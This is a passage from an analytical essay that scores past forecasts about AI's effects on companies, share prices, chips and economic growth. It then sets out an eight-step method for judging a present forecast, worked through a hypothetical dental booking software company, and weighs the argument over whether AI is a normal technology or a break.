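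| Forecast | Can it be resolved? |
|---|---|
| PwC: AI raises China's output by 26% in 2030 | No, because nobody can observe 2030 without AI |
| Lee: shares of four fields in 2023 | Not without a measure that he did not give |
| Schmidt: China better than the United States by 2025 | Yes; wrong for leading models and for computing power |
| Lewis: controls set China back years | Partly; right so far about chips, but models are only months behind |
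| Wennink: China eventually builds the machines | It can come true but can't fail, because it has no date |
| Epoch AI: Chinese developers prefer Western chips, when available, for the next few years | Only if they can buy both kinds freely |
| CFR: Huawei makes less than half of Nvidia's output in 2027 | Yes, after 2027; on course |
| Cottier and Bye: Horinger stays far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028 | Yes, in 2028 |

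The forecast about developers' preferences comes from Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The one about Huawei's output comes from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by the American think tank CFR, which used it to argue for keeping the controls. *China's AI Chip Deficit* claimed that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure unless Huawei's present share is far below 4%, so the paper's conclusion seems more reliable than its arithmetic.

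All the resolvable forecasts in the table concern invention or production. If Ding is right, the more important question is which country's hospitals, factories and offices will use AI best. Surveys of business use in China and the United States define "using AI" differently, so a forecaster would have to choose one measure for both countries and set a date. The changes Ding studied took decades, and 2030 might be too early to test his theory even with good data.

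## Scoring the forecasts already made about AI companies and industries

Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, people were predicting which companies would profit from generative AI (software that produces text, images or code). The oldest of these forecasts are now almost four years old, so we can score some of them.

In *Who Owns the Generative AI Platform?* (2023), Bornstein, Appenzeller and Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked which part of the industry would keep the money. In April 2023, a Google engineer argued in an internal memo that free models would overtake those of Google and OpenAI. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) named its author as Luke Sernau. David Cahn of Sequoia, another venture capital firm, has asked since September 2023 whether AI companies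 can earn back what they spend on chips. He updated his calculations in *AI's $600B Question* (2024) and made predictions for 2026 in *AI in 2026* (2025).

The table also covers growth forecasts by Goldman Sachs and the economist Daron Acemoglu, and a Bank of America survey cited in Stringham's *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era* (2026).

| Forecast | Date | Author and interest | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
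|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure suppliers, above all Nvidia, are the biggest winners | Jan 2023 | Bornstein and colleagues, who invest in start-ups | Nvidia's yearly revenue rose from $27 billion to $216 billion in three years | Right |
| No part of the industry has a lasting advantage | Jan 2023 | The same | Specialist cloud firms have struggled; Nvidia still leads in chips | Too early to say |
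| Free models overtake those of Google and OpenAI | Apr 2023 | Sernau, who wanted Google to publish its models | The best free models are about three months behind | Wrong so far, but undated |
| Meta is the "one clear winner" | Apr 2023 | The same | Chinese companies publish the best free models | Wrong |
| AI revenue falls far short of what the spending requires | Sept 2023, June 2024 | Cahn, who invests in start-ups that gain from cheap computing | By his own sums, the shortfall has grown | Right so far |
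| The spending mainly harms investors | June 2024 | The same | Nvidia's shares have trailed the market since, but most of the returns are not due yet | Too early to say |
| People push back their dates for human-level AI | Dec 2025 | The same | Leading researchers now warn that it is close | Wrong |
| AI adds 1.5 points a year to American productivity growth for ten years | Mar 2023 | Goldman Sachs, which advises companies and investors | No clear speed-up | Too early to say |
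| AI adds at most 0.66% to American productivity over ten years | 2024 | Acemoglu, an academic critic of the industry | No clear speed-up | Too early to say |
| A leading AI infrastructure company announces a spending cut within six months | Nov 2026 | 52% of the fund managers surveyed, who trade these shares | The deadline is May 2027 | Too early to say |

Because of hindsight selection, the verdicts don't add up to a hit rate.

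### Chips, clouds and models

Bornstein and colleagues divided the industry into applications, the models behind them, and infrastructure, meaning chips and cloud computing. They guessed that application firms spent 20 to 40% of their revenue on running models, and that model makers paid about half of theirs to cloud companies. Much of that money then went to Nvidia for chips. Nvidia shares bought the day the article appeared were worth about nine times as much by 3 December 2026, based on the closing prices in Yicai's market report (2026). The S&P 500 index nearly doubled over the same period.

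The article mostly described 2022, though, and its authors said they didn't know what would happen next. They did doubt that anyone's advantage would last, because applications used similar models, models learned from similar data, and cloud companies rented out the same chips.

In June 2024 Cahn was more specific about cloud companies. A railway company that owns the only track between two cities can set its price, but anyone with money can buy chips and rent them out by the hour. He expected prices to fall towards running costs, as they do for airlines. CoreWeave, the best-known specialist in renting out AI chips, is a good test. It went public at $40 a share in March 2025, and the shares passed $180 that June. Its revenue more than doubled in 2025. But on 23 November 2026 the shares closed at $48.38, even after rising 22% that day (24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns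 as CEO on November 23*, 2026). Bornstein and colleagues had correctly predicted that such firms would grow, but most people who bought the shares in mid-2025 lost money.

Model makers did much better than the early forecasts implied. In January 2023 most of them had little revenue, which Bornstein and colleagues thought might be temporary. By July 2026 Anthropic's run rate (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) had reached about $60 billion, according to StrictlyVC (2026), an investor newsletter, up from about $9 billion seven months earlier.

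Anthropic is hard to place in one part of the industry because it trains models but gets much of its revenue from coding tools, which are applications. Google designs chips, trains models, rents out computing and sells applications. Bornstein and colleagues had allowed for such companies. They thought a company that builds both the model and the application would probably win where the AI itself sets a product apart.

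### Why the Google memo was wrong

Sernau based his forecast on how good free models were and how little they cost to train. When volunteers compared answers from ChatGPT and Koala, a free model from Berkeley, they preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Another free model lost to ChatGPT by only 48.3% to 51.7%, and a third such model had cost $300 to train. He concluded that nobody would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

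The weak step in the memo's argument was the claim that the free models were about as good, since the volunteers had judged only short conversations. In May 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, some of whom had built Koala, reported that such models copied ChatGPT's style much better than its accuracy. When Patel and Ahmad published the memo, they said that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with it.

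Sernau was right that companies could not keep their methods secret for long, and free models have stayed only months behind. He didn't expect customers to pay so much for a lead of a few months. He was also arguing within Google that it should publish smaller models of its own. Google did so from 2024 but kept its best models closed.

### Whether the spending will pay

Cahn's calculation has three steps:

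1. Take Nvidia's yearly chip sales.
2. Double them, because chips are about half the cost of a data centre.
3. Double them again, because the firms that rent the computing need a gross margin of 50%.

In 2023 Nvidia was selling chips at a rate of $50 billion a year, and Cahn calculated that the AI industry therefore needed $200 billion of revenue. Even with generous guesses of what the large technology companies would earn from AI, he found a shortfall of $125 billion. By June 2024 he put the revenue needed at $600 billion and the shortfall at $500 billion. StrictlyVC reports that in July 2026 he put the year's spending at $1.5 trillion and the revenue needed at $3 trillion.

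People often compare these totals with one year's revenue, which is too harsh while spending is growing. If data centres last five years, the $3 trillion needed for the 2026 spending works out at $600 billion a year. But if companies spend the same amount every year, by the fifth year they will be running five sets of data centres, each needing $600 billion a year, so yearly revenue will have to reach $3 trillion. The comparison also leaves out gains that companies don't label as AI revenue, such as better-targeted advertising.

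Cahn was right about the gap but less accurate about which companies would fill it. In 2023 he named ten companies that might earn billions from AI, including Apple, Oracle and Tesla. He left out Anthropic, whose revenue run rate is now close to his guess for all ten combined.

His prediction that investors would be the main losers can't be settled yet. Nvidia's shares rose about 15% between the day his 2024 article appeared and 3 December 2026, while the S&P 500 rose about 35%. The four largest buyers of chips expect their free cash flow, the money left after investment, to jump in 2028, according to Torsten Slok, chief economist at the asset manager Apollo, so that year's results will help test the prediction. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey, a record net 38% of fund managers said companies were overinvesting in AI.

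### What share prices predicted

A sudden move in a share price is also a forecast, since investors are betting on who will gain or lose. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) scored American companies on their exposure to generative AI, using scores like those for occupations, and compared the returns of the most and least exposed after ChatGPT's launch. The most exposed companies did better by about 0.4% a day for two weeks, so investors at first treated exposure as good news.

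Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues later studied the month in 2023 when Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT. Shares in the more exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than those in the less exposed ones. The two results agree, but both cover only a few weeks. Over four years, exposure has been a poor guide to who gains. Nvidia and Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, were both among the most exposed large companies in the American study. Nvidia's shares have risen about ninefold since early 2023, but Intuit's fell 58% in the first eleven months of 2026.

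Investors were right that Chegg, an American company that sells homework help, would decline, but they underestimated how far. Its shares fell 48% to about $9 on 2 May 2023, after its chief executive said that ChatGPT was hurting sign-ups. Chegg's revenue roughly halved between 2022 and 2025, and its shares were worth about $1 by the end of 2025. Chegg also blamed Google for answering students' questions directly in its search results.

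Investors were wrong about DeepSeek. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost about $590 billion, or 17% of its market value, because the Chinese firm's R1 model seemed to show that good AI needed far fewer chips. It was the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, predicted instead that cheaper AI would make use soar. Microsoft sells computing, so he had an interest in saying so, but he was right. Nvidia's revenue rose 65% in its next financial year, and its shares regained the loss by June. Even so, Nvidia's closing price on 3 December 2026 was only about 6% above its level before the fall, while the S&P 500 was 21% higher.

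### The 2026 fall in software shares

The largest test so far began in January 2026. Over about ten weeks, the American software index lost more than 26% (Jose 2026, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*), slightly more than the worst-hit gas stock lost in 1878. Traders called it the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", or software rented by subscription. The selling sped up after Anthropic released tools for legal, sales and marketing work (Herbert 2026, *Software Shares Survive the AI Retreat*, a Financial Times article carried in Arabic by Al Bayan). By one count, software companies lost about $2 trillion of value in a year.

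The case that investors were right rests on how software companies charge. Most sell "seats", one for each employee who logs in. If a firm has 100 salespeople and AI agents let 60 do the same work, the firm cancels 40 seats and the software company loses 40% of its revenue from that firm, however good its product is. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* that this is why good companies fell along with weak ones. Some investors also feared that customers would use AI to write their own software.

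Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques (2026) argued in an opinion column, *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, that the panic had hurt several companies that AI would help. Their main example was Salesforce, whose software keeps companies' customer records. They expect AI models to become interchangeable and the records to become more valuable, because an AI agent still needs somewhere to look up a customer and store a contract. Yearly sales of Salesforce's own AI agents had grown from $100 million to $1.5 billion within 18 months.

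That growth is fast, but $1.5 billion is only about 3% of Salesforce's revenue. The shares were down roughly 20% for the year when the column appeared in August. On 3 December they fell another 5%, to $182.88, after the company forecast lower sales than analysts expected, and they are now down about 31% for the year. Someone who bought when the column appeared has lost about 14% so far, though the column was about the long term.

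The April price of software companies as a whole was too low. A fund that holds the sector gained 41% between 13 April and 12 October. Jose reports that analysts raised their forecast of software companies' profit growth in 2026 from 13.8% to 20.6%, and that several thought the fear had been overdone. But that change raises expected profit by only about 6%. The rest of the rebound came from investors paying more for each dollar of expected profit, as Ehsan suspected. The earlier fall came from investors paying less for each dollar, since analysts expected profits to grow throughout. Neither move is much evidence of whether customers are cancelling seats. One strategist told Jose that the real test might come in late 2027, when more data centres are open and AI coding is a bigger threat.

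By late November the software shares in the S&P 500 were slightly down for the year. Herbert found that the average hid very different results for different companies:

| Company | Main product | Share price, January to late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Computer security | Up 89% |
| CrowdStrike | Computer security | Up 72% |
| Salesforce | Customer records | Down more than 30% |
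| Adobe | Design software | Down more than 30% |
| Intuit | Tax and accounting software | Down 58% |

Investors came to see AI-driven hacking as a reason to buy security software, but in January they had sold the whole sector.

Early in 2026, hedge funds' favourite bet was to hold more chip shares and fewer software shares than the market index. It worked for months. The PHLX index of chip companies rose more than 80% in the first half of the year, then lost about 12% in two days in July (Constantin, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*, 2026). The index was up 87.5% for the year in early October and 35.9% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop*, 2026). By late November, the S&P chip index, which gives Nvidia more weight, was below its January level and had done worse than software shares.

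Much of the fall in chip shares had little to do with demand for chips. Nvidia's shares fell 13% when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, and the company lost about $800 billion in market value that week (AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns*, 2026). The shares kept falling despite strong results, then rose 31% on 23 November when the company reinstated him. Investors also worried that the Democrats' win in the midterm elections would bring limits on data centres. Kristina Hooper, a strategist at Man Group, told Herbert that markets do not know who AI's winners and losers will be.

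### The memory shortage

Forecasters gave far less attention to how AI would affect people who buy phones. In December 2026 the market researcher IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise about 29% that year, Android Authority reported, and shipments of phones and of personal computers each to fall about 14%. IDC expects shipments to fall most for the cheapest phones, with those priced under $200 dropping from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

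The cause is that AI chips and phones depend on the same memory factories. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. Nearly all of it comes from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, whose factories also make the ordinary memory in phones and laptops. High-bandwidth memory uses roughly three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory for the same amount of storage. New factories take years to build, so phone makers have to outbid AI companies or go without. IDC says supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the world's memory capacity.

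Well-placed people missed this, though someone could have worked it out from public facts. Bornstein and colleagues named nine companies that design or make AI chips but no memory maker. In December 2025, when memory prices had already been rising for months, Cahn listed the likely bottlenecks for 2026 as chip factories, generators, cooling units and skilled workers. That same month, IDC predicted that phone shipments would fall by 0.9% in 2026, which was right about the direction but not the size.

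The shortage also helped CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that few Americans were thinking about. In August 2026 The Information reported that major PC makers had started to buy its memory. The American AI boom thus created new customers for a Chinese chip industry that American policy has aimed to hold back.

Cahn did better with an earlier second-order forecast. On a podcast in August 2024 (20VC's *Sequoia's David Cahn on AI's $600BN Question*), he called servers, steel and power the pillars of AI's future. Caterpillar makes generators for data centres, and its shares had risen 172% by July 2026, according to Fortune. By then the investor Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 American mortgage crash, was betting that they had risen too far.

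### Economic growth

Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu are far apart on what AI will do for the whole economy. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Goldman's economists estimated that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to the growth of American output per worker, for ten years after wide adoption. That would leave output per worker about 16% higher. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu put the gain in output per unit of labour and capital at no more than 0.66% over ten years. He reached it in four steps:

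1. AI can affect about 20% of the economy's tasks.
2. Companies will find it worth using AI for about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI will cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4% on average.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

The second step is the easiest to doubt because Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of computer vision, and AI has since become much cheaper. If companies used AI for every exposed task, the same method would give about 2.9%, still far below Goldman's figure. His first and third steps rely on evidence about the chatbots of 2023, and today's systems can do much more.

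So far, little growth supports either forecast. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. That gain comes from spending on AI, but both forecasts are about the gain from using it. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Slok went further in October, writing that AI had brought no financial payoff to American companies outside technology (Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says*, 2026).

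This is stronger evidence against Goldman's forecast than for Acemoglu's. Goldman's extra 1.5 percentage points a year would roughly double the usual growth in American productivity, so economists would notice it. Acemoglu's gain is less than 0.07 points a year, which is too small to detect. But Goldman forecast its gain for the ten years after wide adoption, and later in 2023 it said it expected measurable effects from 2027. Factories also took decades to gain much from electric motors.

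### Anthropic's share sale and the falling cost of AI

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public, the largest such sale on record, and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares were about 45% above the $83 offer price. At that level, the company was worth about $2.2 trillion.

Under the assumptions in the Cisco example (a return of 10% a year for ten years, then a price of 20 times profit), a buyer at that price needs Anthropic to earn about $280 billion a year after ten years. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $132 billion in 2025. If Anthropic kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need sales of about $1.1 trillion. Sales would have to grow about 34% a year for a decade from July's run rate. Buyers of Cisco at its peak needed 38%, but Anthropic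 has recently grown far faster than Cisco ever did.

Whether it can keep a quarter of its revenue is a harder question. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a science test written for people with doctorates cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. A company that sold only the same quality of AI would have to sell 13 times as much each year to keep its revenue level.

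Model makers avoid this by selling something better each time, and customers have so far paid for it. Epoch AI's figure is also the cost to the buyer, and a developer's own cost of running a model falls too, so cheaper AI does not have to mean thinner margins. But each lead is short. Over the three months by which the best free models trail, a 13-fold yearly fall amounts to roughly a halving of the price. Anthropic's own filing showed fast revenue growth and improving finances, but also growing commitments to buy computing, competition from free models and heavy dependence on coding, according to Lorica (2026), in *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?*

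The share sale is therefore good evidence against Sernau's view that customers would not pay, but weak evidence that Anthropic will turn that revenue into profit. As a listed company, Anthropic now has to publish its accounts every quarter. The relevant figure is profit after the cost of training the next model, because a developer that stopped training would lose its lead within months.

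## Judging a forecast about AI today: the checks applied in order

Someone who buys Anthropic's shares, or who avoids a career because of AI, relies on a forecast that nobody can score yet. But a reader can still examine it in eight steps:

1. Restate the forecast so that a stranger could score it.
2. Split it into the separate claims that must all come true.
3. Give each claim a probability, assuming that the claims before it have come true.
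4. Compare the result with base rates, meaning how often similar forecasts or events have turned out that way.
5. Ask who will keep the gain.
6. If there is a share price, work out what it already assumes.
7. Find out what the forecaster gains if people believe the forecast.
8. Set a date for review, and write down now what would change your mind.

### An invented software firm

Suppose a commentator writes in December 2026 that AI will ruin a company that sells booking software to dentists. Dental practices pay a monthly fee for each receptionist who uses the software, and the company's shares cost £60 each.

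The commentator gives no date, and "ruin" could mean anything from bankruptcy to a bad year. Someone could score the forecast if it said, "By the end of 2029, the company's yearly revenue will be less than half its 2026 revenue, because dentists use AI to handle bookings." Experienced forecasters also leave out dates. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, 2024) repeats a McKinsey estimate that AI could add $17 trillion to $25 trillion a year to the world economy, and points out that McKinsey does not explicitly say how long this would take.

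The forecast about the software company contains three claims:

- AI that can handle bookings spreads among dentists in time (0.9).
- Dentists then need much less of the company's software (0.6).
- The company fails to adapt, for example by selling an AI receptionist of its own (0.5).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 27% chance of failure. Suppose the shares are worth £20 today if the company is going to fail and £100 if it is not. Their average value is then 0.27 × £20 + 0.73 × £100, or about £78. A price of £60 is halfway between £20 and £100, so it implies a 50% chance of failure.

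The table shows what happens if one of the three probabilities is wrong.

| Change | Chance of ruin | Value of a share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | £78 |
| AI spreads in time: 0.6 instead of 0.9 | 18% | £86 |
| Dentists need less: 0.9 instead of 0.6 | 41% | £68 |
| Company fails to adapt: 0.8 instead of 0.5 | 43% | £65 |

Even if dentists were certain to need less of the software, the chance of ruin would rise only to 45%. Of the three probabilities, only the chance that the company fails to adapt could justify the £60 price by itself, and it would have to be about 93%. Someone with an afternoon to research this forecast should therefore look into what the company is building rather than how fast AI is improving.

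Each probability has to assume that the earlier claims came true, because the claims affect each other. A company whose customers still want its product rarely needs to adapt much. Suppose it would fail to adapt 10% of the time in that case and 50% of the time if customers are leaving. If its overall chance of failing to adapt is about 32%, multiplying by that figure instead of 50% gives a 17% chance of ruin, which is much too low.

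The multiplication also leaves out other causes of failure, such as debt or fraud. If there is a 10% chance that one of these ruins the company when AI does not, the total chance of ruin is 34% and a share is worth about £73.

### Base rates, profits and prices

The three probabilities are guesses, so a reader should compare them with the record. When Arb scored Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, 35% of their predictions about how technology would affect the economy or culture came true. The claims that AI spreads and that dentists then need less software are together a prediction of this kind, with a probability of 54%. A probability that far above 35% needs a specific reason, such as dentists already cancelling. Without one, a reader might cut the 0.6 to 0.4, which reduces the chance of ruin to 18%.

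Another base rate points the other way. Most of the leading software makers of 1981 had dropped out of the top 100 by 1995, though dropping off a list is much less severe than losing half of one's revenue. Choosing a reference class, the group of past cases that a forecaster compares with, is a matter of judgement.

Who keeps the gain can change the answer even when the chance of ruin stays the same. Suppose the company survives by selling an AI receptionist. Rivals can build the same product on the same AI models, so the company may have to cut its price, and dentists would then keep most of the saving. If its shares are worth £70 instead of £100 when it survives, their average value is £56.50. At £60 the shares are slightly too expensive, even though the company will probably survive. The company could charge more if it owned something scarce, such as patient records that dentists cannot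 easily move elsewhere.

A price of £60 looks like a bargain if the share is worth £78 today, but the buyer should check whether the £20 and £100 are values today or forecasts of the share price at the end of 2029. If they are forecasts, a buyer who wants 10% a year has to divide the £78 average by 1.1 three times, which gives about £59, slightly less than the price. The price may also be low because other investors know about cancelled contracts, or because they are selling every software share at once, as many did in early 2026.

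### Interests and review dates

The commentator may sell AI booking tools to dentists, or may have bet that the shares will fall. If so, a reader should rely only on the parts of the argument that others can check. A financial interest does not make a forecast wrong. Nadella's prediction that cheaper AI would increase demand for computing was convenient for Microsoft and correct. The six people who wrote the paper that repeats McKinsey's estimate all work at Google or its parent company. They conclude that past technology has not led to massive job losses, and they want more investment in AI infrastructure, which Google sells. Their summary of past employment may be fair, but their choice of which past technologies to compare with AI deserves more scrutiny.

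The last step is to set a review date, and a recent forecast shows why a reader should keep to it. The forecast concerns an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, forecast that the longest time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, and probably between 15 and 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

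In November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The comparison with Cotra's forecast is rough, because METR had changed to a harder set of tasks. But 27 hours is close to her original figure and well inside her range, so she may have given up on a good forecast too early. We can check this only because she had published a number, a range and a date.

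For the software company, it would be sensible to review the forecast every December until 2029. If AI booking tools are common by the end of 2027, the probability that AI spreads becomes 1. If dentists are still renewing their contracts at that point, a reader might also cut the 0.6 to 0.4, which would lower the chance of ruin to 20%.

### The case that past technologies are a guide

The main objection to all of this is that AI may differ too much from railways, electricity and phones for their record to help. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and expect its full effects on the economy to take decades. They separate three steps that move at different speeds: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations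 start to use them. A breakthrough can speed up the first step without speeding up the other two much.

Their argument does not depend on AI ceasing to improve. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that people should not adopt their view because a new model disappoints, or abandon it because of a breakthrough. The obstacles they have in mind are outside the software. Air traffic controllers, for example, still use technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they add that AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They want reformers to work on speeding up the trials, so they do not treat these delays as fixed.

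Narayanan and Kapoor also give a recent example of someone forecasting a technology better than its effects. In 2021 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a long prediction of what AI would be like in 2026. They call the technical part "eerily accurate", but say that his predictions about social effects overall didn't even get the direction right, which he conceded. This is a single case chosen by his opponents, but it fits what Wise found about much older forecasts.

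Their position has become more conditional since then. In 2025 they said their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the obstacles would remain. In July 2026 Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that it holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). He still doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. But he and Kapoor have written that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

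### The case that AI is a break

Critics reply that slow early effects do not show which reference class AI belongs in. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier inventions. There are three main reasons to expect a break from the pattern of those inventions.

Kinniment and colleagues found that METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Companies can also start using an AI agent without building a new factory, so the delay that held back electric motors may be shorter for AI. But time horizons don't measure the changes organizations must make first, such as a hospital changing its rules before it can use the result.

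A second reason is that AI might replace human labour in general. In the translation example, software could create jobs for translators because people still did six of the ten hours of work. If AI did all ten, extra demand would create no jobs for translators. If AI could also do the new jobs that people usually move into, the past record of employment would be a poor guide.

AI cannot yet do a whole job. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research, and the best two models earned 65% of the marks on average. AI had failed every task in an earlier trial based on one researcher's work, but the two sets of tasks differ, so they do not measure the rate of improvement. An employer cannot easily dismiss someone whose replacement does two-thirds of the job. The journalist Derek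 Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI could not perform any job from 2022 from start to finish.

The strongest reason to expect a break is that AI may speed up AI research. METR investigated this at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the speedup. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

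Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Cotra works at METR, but she did not take part in the study or see the full version.

Tests of whether AI can do research alone gave much weaker results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recently published one they had never seen. The better of the two models achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after running experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the papers their AI agents wrote. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon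 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These results can be consistent with research going twice as fast. Suppose 60% of a researcher's time goes on writing code and running experiments, and AI makes this part ten times faster. A project then takes 46% of the old time (40% plus 6%), so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. However much faster this part becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 2.5 times until AI also takes over some of the other 40%, such as deciding what to try. The case for a break therefore depends on AI getting better at judgement, which is hard to train because nobody can check the answers automatically. In late 2026 AI was improving fastest at work that can be checked automatically.

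### Which checks survive a break

If AI does turn out to be a break, the eight steps do not all fail together.

| Check | If AI is a break |
|---|---|
| Restate, split, and give conditional probabilities | Still works, because it is arithmetic and clear wording |
| Compare with base rates | Mostly fails for speed, jobs and the survival of firms |
| Ask who keeps the gain | The question still works, but the scarce thing may be different, such as chips or electricity |
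| Work out what the price assumes | Still works, but the values for success and failure are harder to guess |
| Note the forecaster's interest | Still works |
| Set a date for review | Still works, but reviews need to be more frequent |

A reader who is unsure whether AI is a break from earlier technologies can make a forecast for each case and average the two, weighted by how likely each case seems. For the software company, suppose that if AI is a break, it is certain to spread in time, with a 90% chance that dentists need less software and a 90% chance that the company then fails to adapt. The chance of ruin is 81% in that case, compared with 27% if AI is like earlier technologies. A reader who gives a break a 20% chance would put the overall chance of ruin at about 38% and the value of a share at about £70. The market price of £60 would be right for someone who thought the chance of a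 break was about 43%.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing assumptions from the two views can produce an inconsistent forecast. Averaging avoids this because the reader first makes a complete, consistent forecast under each view.

### What expert panels expect

The largest recent survey of economists on this subject, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), used a similar method. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete, and the researchers paid the economists and AI experts $100 an hour.

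Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and gave each a probability. Then they forecast American economic growth and other outcomes, first overall and then for each of the three levels of progress. The researchers checked whether each person's answers were consistent. Someone who expects growth of 2%, 3% and 4% in the three cases cannot consistently expect 5% overall. The researchers contacted people whose answers were inconsistent and let them change their forecasts.

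| Group | Yearly growth, 2045–49, overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. Experts disagreed mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Effects are also what past forecasters got wrong most often.

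Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited to the panel (3%) completed the survey, so their views may be unusual. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but that can't correct for everything. Some of the forecasts may also be out of date. In the slow case, AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. By METR's measure, public models passed roughly that level in 2026, though METR's tasks are easier to check than most freelance work, and the slow case also covers robots and research.

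The Forecasting Research Institute, which worked on this survey, also runs a three-year panel called LEAP, which had 339 experts at its launch in 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round with questions on technology companies' valuations and hiring, the closest thing in these surveys to a question about who will win. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the first time the institute repeated a question from the first round, which was about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeated questions show how quickly experts change their minds.

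Readers should check the exact wording of such questions. One LEAP question asked people to predict how a later panel would vote on which description of AI progress fitted best, and the institute at first presented the answers misleadingly. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20% for "rapid" even though they think rapid progress has no chance of happening. According to readers' comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics pointed out the error. In 2026 Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary of another round left out the caution in its full report.

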